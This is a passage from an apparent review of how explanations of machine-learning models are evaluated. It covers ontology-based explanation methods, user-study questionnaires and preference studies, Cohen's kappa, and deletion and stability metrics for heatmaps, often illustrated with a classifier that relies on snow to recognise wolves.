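*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) criticises the earlier studies for using labels of whole objects and analysing only one late layer. As a result, those studies could show which objects a neuron responds to but not which visual properties matter. The newer study uses measured properties of small patches and analyses three layers. With a suitable measure of brightness, this approach might separate snow from pale ground.

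In *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024), 300 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk compared explanations for pairs of picture sets. A person wrote one explanation, the language model GPT-4 another, and a concept induction program called ECII the third. Participants compared them two at a time, with about 100 responses per trial, and some trials included random words to catch people who weren't paying attention. Participants liked the human explanations most, then GPT-4's, then ECII's.

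This is the largest study of ontology-based explanations with people, and the method with a formal ontology came last. However, participants gave preferences and did not have to predict what any model would do. GPT-4 may simply have chosen more natural words. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) cites an earlier study by Widmer et al. as evidence that people find concept induction's labels meaningful, but people can find those labels meaningful and still prefer others.

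### A decision tree that prefers general terms

Ontologies can also help explain a whole model. Trepan is an older algorithm that imitates a neural network with a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a final result. It runs the network on many examples, finds the question that best separates the network's outputs, and repeats this for each branch. It also generates new examples for the lower branches, where there would otherwise be too few.

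Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed how the algorithm chooses its questions. The standard criterion is information gain:

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σⱼ (|Sⱼ|/|S|) × H(Sⱼ)

Here S is the set of examples that reach a question, Sⱼ is the subset with the j-th value of feature X, and |S| is the number of examples in S. H measures how mixed the network's answers are. It is 0 if they are all the same and 1 if two answers are equally common. A feature therefore has a high gain if knowing its value makes the network's answer easier to predict.

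The new version reduces the gain of features whose concepts are very specific:

IC(X) = 1 − log(n_X)/log(n)

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X, S)

n is the number of concepts in the ontology, and n_X is the number that are at least as specific as X, including X itself and an empty concept that sits below everything. In a small loan ontology with n = 13, "loan applicant" has n_X = 2, so IC = 1 − log 2/log 13 = 0.73. The very general concept "entity" has n_X = 12, which gives an IC of 0.03 (the paper prints 0.04).

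Suppose one feature has a gain of 0.30 and an IC of 0.73, while another has a gain of 0.10 and an IC of 0.03. Their adjusted gains are 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.081 and 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.097. The algorithm chooses the second feature, although it provides only a third as much information about the network's answers.

Features that are missing from the ontology get an adjusted gain of zero, so the tree never uses them. *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations* (2021), the longer version of the paper, gives an example of a small tree for loan decisions. Credit history and education disappeared from the tree because the ontology had no concepts for them, and gender became the first question because it was more general than being married or self-employed. An auditor who read this tree might conclude that the bank's network relies mainly on gender, even though the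 order of the questions came partly from the ontology.

Confalonieri and colleagues measured how often each tree gave the same answer as the network. For loans, the average was 92.75% for ordinary trees and 92.64% for ontology-based ones. For heart disease, it was 89.25% and 88.17%. They present the drop in agreement as small and worth accepting for clearer trees, which is fair if someone only wants to predict the network's answers. But if two trees that use different questions agree with the network almost equally often, that agreement can't show which features the network uses.

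#### The comprehension experiment

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees with 63 students, friends and acquaintances, of whom 28 had a PhD and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees. Each person saw trees about either loans or heart disease, in three sizes, built with and without an ontology. Nobody knew which trees had been built with one. The participants applied a tree to a described case, judged whether a feature could affect the outcome, and said what someone could do to change an unfavourable outcome.

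| Task | Correct, ordinary tree | Correct, with ontology | Time, ordinary tree | Time, with ontology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the tree to a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge whether a feature matters | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find a way to change the outcome | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. The ontology-based trees were slightly simpler on average, but their advantage in the first two tasks remained after controlling for complexity. Participants also felt more confident with these trees and rated them easier to understand.

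This is the best evidence that an ontology can improve an explanation for people. However, answers were counted as correct when they agreed with the tree, which sometimes disagreed with the network. Averaged over both subjects, the ontology-based trees matched the network about 90.4% of the time. If people's mistakes were independent of the tree's, people would have agreed with the network in roughly 0.94 × 0.904 + 0.06 × 0.096 = 86% of cases, where the second term covers errors that cancel out. The same calculation for ordinary trees gives 80%, so the ontology-based trees would probably still have an advantage in a forward simulation test.

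The participants never saw the ontology, only trees with different features. They may have benefited simply from more familiar words, and a developer who picked familiar features by hand might have achieved the same result. The study also used only twelve trees, so the quirks of a few could have influenced the averages.

### An ontology of explanations

A developer can also use an ontology to decide what kind of explanation to give. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, defined nine types of explanation and listed the information that each requires. Four of them are:

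| Type | Typical question | Required information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | Why option A rather than option B? | Facts that support A, and facts that would have led to B |
| Counterfactual | What if this input had been different? | Other inputs and the recommendation they would produce |
| Case-based | Where else has this recommendation applied? | A similar earlier case |
| Scientific | Which studies support this? | Results from research |

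In one example, a doctor asks why a system recommends drug B over drug A. This question calls for a contrastive explanation, so the system has to give a reason for B (treatment guidelines prefer it) and a reason against A (it is not sufficient for this patient). Such an explanation addresses Miller's point that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another.

Chari and colleagues studied how clinicians used a prototype for diabetes care and found that more than half of the explanations the clinicians needed were of two other types: *everyday* explanations, which draw on general knowledge and experience, and *contextual* ones, which refer to the wider situation. Heatmaps and concept scores provide neither. But they evaluated the ontology itself only by checking that it could answer five questions a system designer might ask, such as what a scientific explanation consists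 of.

They later built a system around it, which Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, tested on a diabetes dataset. A user might ask why a woman of a certain age and weight has a higher risk of diabetes. The system then works in three stages:

1. A language model converts the question into a logical form and identifies the type of explanation it calls for.
2. The system looks up this type in the ontology and runs a suitable method. For a contrastive explanation this is SHAP, an attribution method, and for a counterfactual one it is a program that searches for changed inputs with a different result.
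3. A language model turns the output into a written answer.

The first stage was unreliable. According to the published results, the language model identified the correct type for 27 of 53 test questions. It recognised none of the five contrastive questions and only one of the 14 case-based ones. The ontology cannot help if the system looks up the wrong type. Chari and colleagues ran these tests in 2024, and current language models would probably do much better. The third stage also had problems. The written answers scored only 25% on an automated measure of how well they kept to the information they were based on.

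Twenty students and researchers who worked with AI each rated 15 randomly chosen answers. For every type of explanation, between 90% and 95% of responses were neutral or positive. On a five-point scale, the average rating for "I understand this AI system correctly due to the explanation" ranged from 3.00 for case-based explanations to 4.08 for explanations about the data.

Chari and colleagues report that 67% of participants were satisfied with the system as a whole. That figure is the average over nine statements, including "I want to know more about what the AI did", which people might agree with because the explanation was inadequate. Only 33% were neutral or positive about the statement that they were confident in the system, and the same share were neutral or positive about the statement that they liked to use it for decisions. All nine percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so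 only 15 of the 20 participants seem to have answered these questions. The study had no comparison system, so it can't show whether the ontology made any difference.

### OCCAM, an ontology built from the model's behaviour

The ontologies so far came from people or from Wikipedia, and may not fit what a network computes. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) instead builds one from experiments on the classifier. A language model that can read images lists the concepts in a picture, and other programs outline each one and paint over it. As with occlusion, the drop in the classifier's score measures the concept's effect. OCCAM repeats this for many pictures and stores the results as linked facts about pictures, concepts and classes. A language model can then query these facts and write a report on how the classifier recognises wolves in general. Because the concepts don't come from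 a fixed list and can include background objects, OCCAM has a good chance of finding the snow.

The reports can still mislead. According to one, a classifier relies on "parrot", "avian" and "plumage" to recognise macaws, and the beak and eyes matter little. But painting over a parrot presumably removes the whole bird, including its beak and eyes, so a large effect is almost inevitable whatever part of the bird the classifier uses.

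To test the value of the ontology, Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as plain text, as a flat structured file, or as an ontology it could query. Four other language models and 30 people from Mechanical Turk rated the resulting reports from 1 to 5 for how well a set of pictures supported them:

| Form of the evidence | Average of four language-model judges | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
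| Plain text | 4.25 | 4.55 |
| Flat structured file | 4.20 | 4.33 |
| Ontology | 4.80 | 4.70 |

The ontology-based reports scored highest with every judge, but the evidence is weak. The reports covered only five classes, so if a language-model judge scored one report one point higher, the average would rise by 0.2. Language models may also be unreliable judges. The human judges preferred the ontology-based reports to plain text by only 0.15 points, and Russo and colleagues say that these ratings should not count as a formal user study. The queries may also have helped more than the formal definitions, since they let the language model retrieve totals and averages without reading everything.

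### Do the benefits justify the cost?

The main argument for ontologies is that they give terms a shared, explicit meaning. This works well for software, but readers may not share that meaning. In one of Sarker and colleagues' tests, the program described warehouses as containing "neither furniture nor industrial supply". "Industrial supply" was necessary because SUMO does not classify a shelf as furniture, which would surprise most people. Other descriptions used terms such as "SentientAgent" for pictures with people in them. Confalonieri and Guizzardi accept that an ontology can be hard to understand and may need its own explanation.

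Experts may also disagree about the categories. A photographer would call the snow in the husky picture background, while an ecologist might call it habitat and consider it reasonable evidence for a wolf. The ontology at the start of this section classes snow as background, and a user who sees only the warning "suspect prediction" would not know that an ecologist might disagree. But the definition is written down, so the ecologist can find it and object, whereas each viewer of a heatmap makes this judgement privately.

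Adjusting the level of detail is useful too, but a more general statement can be false even if the detailed one was true. Confalonieri and Guizzardi give a simplified example about heart attacks. For a doctor, the explanation mentions asymptomatic chest pain, an upsloping segment and a probability of 89%. For a patient, software replaces the two medical findings with "high blood pressure" and the number with "high risk". But doctors measure blood pressure directly, and it was not one of the findings in the detailed explanation. A patient could reasonably conclude that lowering their blood pressure would change the prediction.

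Automatic consistency checks find only some kinds of errors. In OCCAM, for example, a reasoner checks that every record of an edit is linked only to pictures and concepts. This protects the data from mix-ups, especially when someone combines results from several models. The check cannot detect that the painted-over region was too large, or that the model responds to pale ground rather than to snow.

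The amount of work an ontology requires depends mostly on the subject. For the loan and heart data, Confalonieri and colleagues had to write ontologies of 28 and 29 classes. Confalonieri and Guizzardi suggest linking data to existing general ontologies instead, but say that people must supervise and adjust the links. This may be worthwhile in medicine, where large ontologies already exist. For a single wolf classifier, looking at a few dozen heatmaps would probably take less work.

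The most serious objection is that an ontology can make an explanation reflect the categories of the subject more and the model's computation less, as happened when credit history disappeared from the loan tree. This is not inevitable. Confalonieri and colleagues describe Doctor XAI, which explains predictions about patients by using a medical ontology to find patients with similar illnesses and then studying what the model predicts for them. Its explanations could match the model better than those made without the ontology, although its developers did not test whether people understood them. Using an ontology to choose the test cases therefore seems safer than using it to choose the words of the explanation.

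Ghidalia and colleagues found 128 studies that combined ontologies with machine learning, for many purposes besides explanation. The evidence from people about explanations, however, is limited to the tree experiment, the preference studies of concept induction, the ratings of MetaExplainer and the informal check of OCCAM. None compared an ontology-linked explanation with a heatmap or with a plain list of the same concepts, and none asked people to predict a model's output or find a planted fault. The user studies that Saeed and Omlin called for in 2021 are still largely missing.

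A simple but useful experiment could show one group "snow 0.9" for several of the wolf classifier's answers, and show another group the same score with a note that snow is part of the background. Both groups would then predict the classifier's answers for new pictures and decide whether it is safe to use. The experiment should also include classifiers with a fault that the ontology wrongly treats as normal, to test whether people stop looking for problems when the software does not flag any.

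## Ratings and preferences, and why judges disagree

Most of the evidence from people about ontology-linked explanations consists of ratings of one explanation or preferences between two. Researchers collect such opinions for every explanation format because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no correct answer to check against. Before treating a high score as a sign of quality, readers need to know what the questionnaire measures and why two people often score the same explanation differently.

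### What the questionnaires measure

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes two instruments. Researchers who did not build the system use the *goodness checklist* to judge an explanation on its own, for properties such as clarity and precision. People who have used the system fill in the *satisfaction scale*, rating from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree with eight statements, for example that the explanation "seems complete", is "useful to my goals" and lets them judge when to trust the system. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand, so a high score does not show that they actually understand.

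*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) adapts a popular usability questionnaire into the *System Causability Scale*. Its ten statements include "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality" and "I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner". The score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50. In the paper's example, a doctor rated a tool that estimates the risk of heart disease, giving 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4 and 5, for a score of 43/50 = 0.86.

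This is further from perfect than it sounds, because the lowest possible score is 0.2 and someone who is neutral about everything gives 0.6. Furby and colleagues, who used the scale with their clinicians and card players, treat 0.68 as average. That figure seems to come from the older usability questionnaire, which is scored differently. Holzinger and colleagues give no average for their own scale.

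There is little evidence that these instruments work. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners which statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction, and found reasonable support for all but one. They dropped that statement, which was about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was the only negative statement. Every statement on both scales is now favourable to the explanation, so a person who agrees with everything out of politeness gives it the highest possible score.

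Hoffman and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale, which is good. This statistic measures how closely the answers to different statements rise and fall together. It doesn't measure whether judges agree with each other or whether their ratings are right. The answers may also go together because people form one overall impression and repeat it. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which covers 30 scenarios, ratings of feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust all rose with overall satisfaction. Each quality could contribute to satisfaction, or people who liked an explanation could have rated it higher on everything.

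Hoffman and colleagues tested whether their satisfaction scale separates good explanations from bad ones on eight volunteers. Good explanations of everyday technology averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant (p < 0.08). The published scale has eight statements with five-point answers, so its maximum is 40, and the volunteers must have used a different version. One of the bad explanations was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes from the same place went, which could satisfy someone who knows nothing about forecasting.

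*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) mentions only one small pilot study in medicine as validation of the System Causability Scale. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts which statements were necessary. The Italian version leaves out "most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly" because the experts gave it so little support. Nobody has yet tested whether people answer that version the same way a second time.

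### What people say they prefer

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Sunnie Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings, and showed them mock-ups of several kinds of explanation. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, people preferred concepts to heatmaps and examples because concepts resemble the way people reason and explain. That resemblance is a good reason to find an explanation easy to follow, but it isn't evidence that the app recognises birds that way.

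Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked how many concepts people want. They recruited 125 participants online and showed each of them ten photographs of scenes. Three groups ticked which concepts were present, from a list of 8, 16 or 32 depending on the group, and the explanation turned their ticks into a score for each of four possible answers. A fourth group saw example pictures for each answer instead.

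| Explanation | Concepts present that people noticed | Median time per picture | Model's answer predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Participants then saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, and chose the size they preferred. The most popular size was 16, with 33%, while 73% chose 16 or fewer and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying below 32. This is useful advice because existing methods often use hundreds of concepts, but the cutoff of 32 partly reflects the sizes offered, which didn't include 24 or 48. Longer lists also took more time and attention without making people's predictions noticeably worse, so the case for a limit rests on effort and preference.

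Recent preference studies that compare formats mostly come from medicine. Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHiRPE*, built a classifier that estimates from interview transcripts whether a person is at risk of psychosis. They presented the same kind of attribution scores in several ways, and 28 clinical experts rated how interpretable each format was:

| Format | Average rating (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- |
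| Bar chart of influential words | 2.18 |
| Heatmap over the transcript | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative summary | 4.08 |
| Several narrative summaries | 4.21 |
| The most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with a narrative | 4.32 |

The symptom chart is essentially a concept list, and its rating was more than a point higher than the heatmap's, although both came from attribution scores for the same classifier. Presentation alone can evidently change a rating a lot. The narratives also contain more than the scores, because a language model writes them from the influential sentence, its neighbours and a quotation from the patient. The reader therefore cannot tell which part affected the classifier. Fong and colleagues did not test whether the experts could predict the classifier's answers or catch its mistakes.

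In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians in Bangladesh judged explanations of three cases of maternal health risk, and chose a combined explanation over single methods in 30 of 42 answers. The clinicians all had less than five years' experience, and the answers are not independent because each person gave three. Still, the result agrees with Fong and colleagues' result and with Müller's finding that heatmaps combined with concepts helped people more than heatmaps alone.

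Text also did well in a study of fake product reviews. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake. They then instructed a language model to explain a classifier's answers using the cues these people mentioned, such as a lack of personal detail. In a second study, 166 people found these explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive than highlighted words.

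That is almost bound to happen when an explanation contains the reasons people would have given. If the classifier relies on something else, the explanation has the same problem as the one about the wolf's pointed ears. Naveed and colleagues do not claim that their format is better in general, and they would reply that an explanation should help people make sense of an answer. That is a reasonable aim for a shopper who wants to think a review over, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier does would be better off with the highlighted words.

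*Interactivity x Explainability* found that a less popular kind of explanation could be more instructive. The ordinary concept explanations confused 16 of the 24 participants. Some of them turned to a version that let them edit the bird, for example by changing the colour of its wing, and watch the explanation change. Half of all participants found this version overwhelming and preferred one that simply labelled parts of the bird. But editing the bird helped six people read the explanation that had confused them more accurately.

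### High ratings without understanding

Buçinca and colleagues ran two online experiments to test whether simpler ways of evaluating explanations predict how well people make decisions with an AI's help. Some participants predicted an AI's answers from its explanations, a task called forward simulation, and others made decisions with the AI's help. Success at forward simulation did not predict success on the decisions. Neither did participants' ratings of trust and preference, even when the ratings were about the decision task itself. The result therefore counts against relying on forward simulation alone, as well as against relying on ratings.

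*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people can tell a useful explanation from an empty one. The 189 participants had to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming a state pension. They saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. A third of the participants also got a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Another third got an empty one, which only restated that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most money. The rest got no explanation.

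In a test without explanations, people who had read useful ones were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.87 for those who had read none. The difference between the useful and empty groups was clearly significant, yet their satisfaction with the AI differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier study with chess puzzles, also found no significant difference in satisfaction, although the useful explanations improved people's test results.

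But the wording of the question mattered. Agreement with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent" had almost no relation to people's errors (a correlation of −0.07). People who agreed more strongly that the explanations had been helpful tended to err less (−0.32), as did those who agreed that the practice had prepared them well (−0.39). These ratings may have matched people's errors more closely because people gave them after the test, which had shown them how far off they were.

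Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) observed the effect of a test more directly in *I think I get your point, AI!*. They showed 40 people in supervised sessions, and 107 more online, how much each attribute had contributed to single predictions. People rated their understanding of the model, answered questions about it, and then rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, just as people rate their understanding of a zipper lower after trying to explain how it works. Participants had difficulty partly because they had to work out the model's general behaviour from explanations of individual cases.

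People who understand everything an explanation states can still draw wrong conclusions about what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues studied this with 200 people and a model that predicts the risk of a disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" for two statements, one that the explanation gave enough information to judge and one that it did not. For example, a chart of feature importance shows how much the model relies on body weight overall, but not whether a higher weight raises or lowers the predicted risk.

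| Explanation | Correct about what it states |
| --- | --- |
| Map of how two features change the answer | 85% |
| Chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50% |

On the statements that the explanations left open, people did much worse. They recognised this for counterfactuals 39% of the time, and for the other three kinds only about 20% to 27% of the time, judging by the statistical model that Xuan and colleagues report. With the importance chart and the full model, those who drew the false conclusion were also more confident than those who saw that they could not know. (People were similarly confident about DINOv2's features, which they understood poorly.)

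A rating of "easy to understand" does not show whether people will draw false inferences from an explanation. A reader of "snow 0.9, pointed ears 0.4" could find it very clear and still wrongly infer that the answer would change to "husky" without the snow. Xuan and colleagues found that people rated the map and the importance chart easiest, and overread them more than counterfactuals. But people also overread the full model, which they found hard, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the two easy formats. The data therefore do not support the paper's stronger conclusion that the explanations people find easy are also the most misleading. Some participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" because test questions usually have an answer.

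### Which disagreements are errors

Suppose a biologist gives the snow heatmap 5 out of 5 and an engineer gives it 2. The biologist wants to know which photographs to check by hand, and a bright patch of snow is enough for that. To repair the classifier, the engineer needs to know whether it responds to snow or to pale ground. Both scores are right for their purpose. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a study by Liao and others in which experts and end users chose the most important properties of an explanation for different tasks. The ranking changed with the task, for both loans and medical diagnosis.

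People with the same purpose can also value different things. In a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants explained how many concepts they wanted. One wrote "the lesser, the better", while another chose 32 because it was "the most correct". More training would not settle which of them is right. An average of their scores would describe neither person, and an explanation that half the readers love and half cannot use could get the same average as one that everyone finds mediocre.

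Differences in expertise are harder to classify. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, people with more education understood more of what the explanations stated and noticed more of what they left out. If a layperson misreads a chart and calls it clear, the rating is wrong about that person's own understanding. But it is also evidence that the chart misleads laypeople, so a researcher should not simply discard it or let experts outvote it. Reporting laypeople's and experts' ratings separately keeps this information.

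Judges sometimes disagree because the criteria are vague. "Complete" could mean that an explanation lists everything the model used, or everything the reader wanted to know. In their review of user studies, Zhang and colleagues list scales that researchers wrote themselves among the common instruments, so the same word may stand for different questions in different papers. Other disagreement is noise, as when a tired rater clicks 3 instead of 4, or scores an explanation harshly because the one before it was excellent. Researchers should reduce both kinds, since they can learn nothing from either about the explanation or its readers.

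When raters disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong. An experiment can settle, for example, whether the classifier would still answer "husky" without the snow. Ratings are the wrong way to answer such questions, even when the raters agree closely.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The share of cases in which two judges agree is a poor measure, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

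κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two judges agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each had handed out the same number of each verdict at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two biologists judge 100 explanations (invented numbers):

| | Second biologist: clear | Second biologist: unclear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First biologist: clear | 70 | 10 |
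| First biologist: unclear | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 explanations, so pₒ = 0.80. Each calls 80% of the explanations clear, so by chance both would say "clear" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "unclear" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. This makes pₑ = 0.68, and

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

So 80% agreement is much less impressive than it sounds. If each biologist had called only half of the explanations clear and they had still agreed on 80, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Since kappa depends this much on how common each verdict is, a paper should also print the table. For ratings from 1 to 5, weighted kappa is better because it counts a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

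A single kappa does not show where a disagreement comes from, but comparing several can. If biologists and engineers each agree well within their own group but the two groups disagree, the difference is probably real, and each group may need its own explanation. If biologists disagree among themselves, the researcher can ask them to rate the same explanations again a week later. Those who contradict their earlier scores are adding noise, while those who repeat them but differ from their colleagues are probably reading the question differently or want different things. Asking for their reasons should show which.

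A high kappa is still compatible with a false explanation. Two biologists who both believe the story about the pointed ears agree perfectly.

### Better ways to ask for judgements

The easiest improvement is to tell judges who the user is and what the task is before collecting any ratings. Judges are much less likely to differ in how they interpret "Would this help you decide which photographs to check by hand?" than "Is this a good explanation?", and the results of Liao and others suggest that answers will differ between tasks.

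It also helps to measure what people do instead of asking them to rate explanations with adjectives. Elisha and colleagues, for example, measured how similarly different people named the same concept. Such tests can expose problems that ratings hide. Participants in the study by Grobrügge and colleagues called lookalike concepts recognisable but often failed to match them. The "cannot infer" questions used by Xuan and colleagues can likewise expose overconfident readings.

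Training raters is often recommended, but there is little evidence in this field that it helps. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues began their survey with examples of interpretable and uninterpretable concepts and explained why they classified each one as they did. The survey had no comparison group that skipped the examples, so we can't tell whether they improved the ratings. They may have made people agree more by teaching them the researchers' taste. Instructions can also fail, as the warning about too much similarity did in the railway experiment. A sensible test would be to train half of the raters and check whether their scores predict other people's success at a task better than the untrained raters' scores do.

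There is better evidence for testing comprehension before asking for ratings. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' study lowered their ratings after a test, and in the pension experiment, where people saw their errors before giving ratings, some of the ratings were correlated with performance. But a correlation of −0.39 leaves most of the variation in people's errors unexplained, so the test results should count for more than the ratings that follow them.

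A study of ratings should also include a meaningless explanation. If it scores as well as the real one, the ratings measure something other than content. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and others in which empty explanations raised trust in a food recommendation system as much as real ones did. They also cite one by Nourani and others in which people responded differently to meaningful and meaningless heatmaps. The second result suggests that ratings can reflect content, but a heatmap can look meaningless because it is faithful to a bad model, as when it highlights the snow around the husky. For pictures, a better control would be a heatmap that looks sensible but is false, such as one that highlights the husky's muzzle and ears. If people rate it above the faithful one, their ratings should not decide which method to use.

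Lastly, papers should report how well the judges agreed, for each group of users. Many don't, sometimes because they have no independent judgements to compare. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, for example, one researcher coded all of the recorded sessions and refined the categories with the rest of the team. If a second person had independently coded even a few sessions, readers would have some idea of how much the themes depended on who did the coding.

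## Automated metrics and language models as judges

Raters can agree closely and still be wrong about a model, and collecting their opinions takes time, so many researchers prefer scores that a program can compute. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences. One in three supported its method only with anecdotal evidence, and one in five evaluated it with users.

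Nauta and colleagues propose checking twelve properties instead of one overall quality. The properties include correctness (which is close to faithfulness), compactness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time series, turns several of these into tests. For continuity, it changes the input slightly and checks whether the explanation stays similar. For coherence, it checks whether different explanation methods agree, though agreement is weak evidence because several methods can share an error. Researchers can run many such metrics on the same explanations with Quantus, a software toolkit by Hedström and others.

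### Deletion curves

In a deletion test, the class probability should fall quickly as a program removes the parts that the heatmap ranks highest. Suppose that one heatmap of the husky picture ranks the snow first and another ranks the muzzle and ears first (invented numbers):

| Share of the picture removed | "Wolf", snow first | "Wolf", muzzle and ears first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
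| 25% | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The usual score is the area under the curve. For the first heatmap it is

0.25 × (0.80/2 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05/2) = 0.24

and for the second it is 0.55. Lower is better, so the test correctly prefers the heatmap over the snow. An insertion test works in the opposite direction. It starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

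A score of 0.24 means little without a comparison. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) suggests comparing it with the scores from removing parts in random order and in the most damaging order a brute-force search can find.

### Why the replacement matters

A program can't leave a hole in a picture, so it has to replace the pixels it removes. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 replacements, including black, random noise and the average colour nearby, by using each to rank more than 15 attribution methods on the same network. The rankings by deletion score differed so much that a researcher could favour a method by choosing a replacement that suited it.

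They prove that this happens even in a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one pixel has value 0.1 and weight 5, and another has value 0.9 and weight 2. Setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.5, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1.8, so the second seems more important. If the test instead adds noise that averages 0.5, the first pixel changes the score by 2.5 on average and the second by 1.0, so the first seems more important. The best method for the first test multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, while the best for the second uses the gradient alone. Both rankings are valid because each measures the effect of a different change to the pixels.

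A good replacement should remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. Picard and colleagues found that, among the usual replacements, those that did better on one count did worse on the other. Networks also confidently classified most images that contained only the replacement, so grey or black is not a neutral input.

Picard and colleagues use the husky picture to show how filling the gap with a realistic image can fail. If a generative model fills the area where snow was removed, it will probably paint more snow. The "wolf" score then stays high, and the heatmap gets a bad result even though it is faithful. If the program removes the dog instead, the generative model may fill that space with snow too.

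The paper's own replacement is an image designed to produce zero activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It offers a better compromise between the two requirements, but this doesn't establish that the resulting rankings are correct. Insertion rankings were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the test mostly measured how the network handles such images.

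Others have tried to repair the test by retraining the network on pictures with parts removed. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a method called ROAR does this to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images. Later work found that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. A retrained network could, for example, learn to identify a wolf from a wolf-shaped hole. Arras and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the retrained network is no longer the one that needed explaining.

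*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that deletion and insertion tests check only the model's output, which an altered picture may produce through a different internal route. This problem would remain even if the removed parts of the picture were replaced perfectly. Given this limitation, it is less surprising that Colin and colleagues found no link between deletion scores and how much heatmaps helped people.

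### Stability and known answers

A stability test changes the input slightly and compares the explanations before and after. If the scores for snow and pointed ears change from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.5), the cosine similarity between the two pairs is 0.99. If they instead change to (0.4, 0.9), the similarity is 0.74.

Large changes in an explanation are a warning sign if the model's behaviour has barely changed. But stability is easy to achieve without faithfulness, since a program that answered "pointed ears" for every picture would be perfectly stable. Another quick check replaces the network's weights with random numbers, which should change the explanation. If a heatmap stays the same, it evidently depends on the picture and not on what the network learned. Arras and colleagues accept this test as a sanity check, but not as a measure of how good an explanation is.

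The most direct test compares an explanation with a known answer. Researchers often check whether a heatmap highlights the object named by the label. This check is unreliable for ordinary photographs because the network may be using the background. The faithful heatmap of the husky picture would fail the check because it highlights the snow, not the dog.

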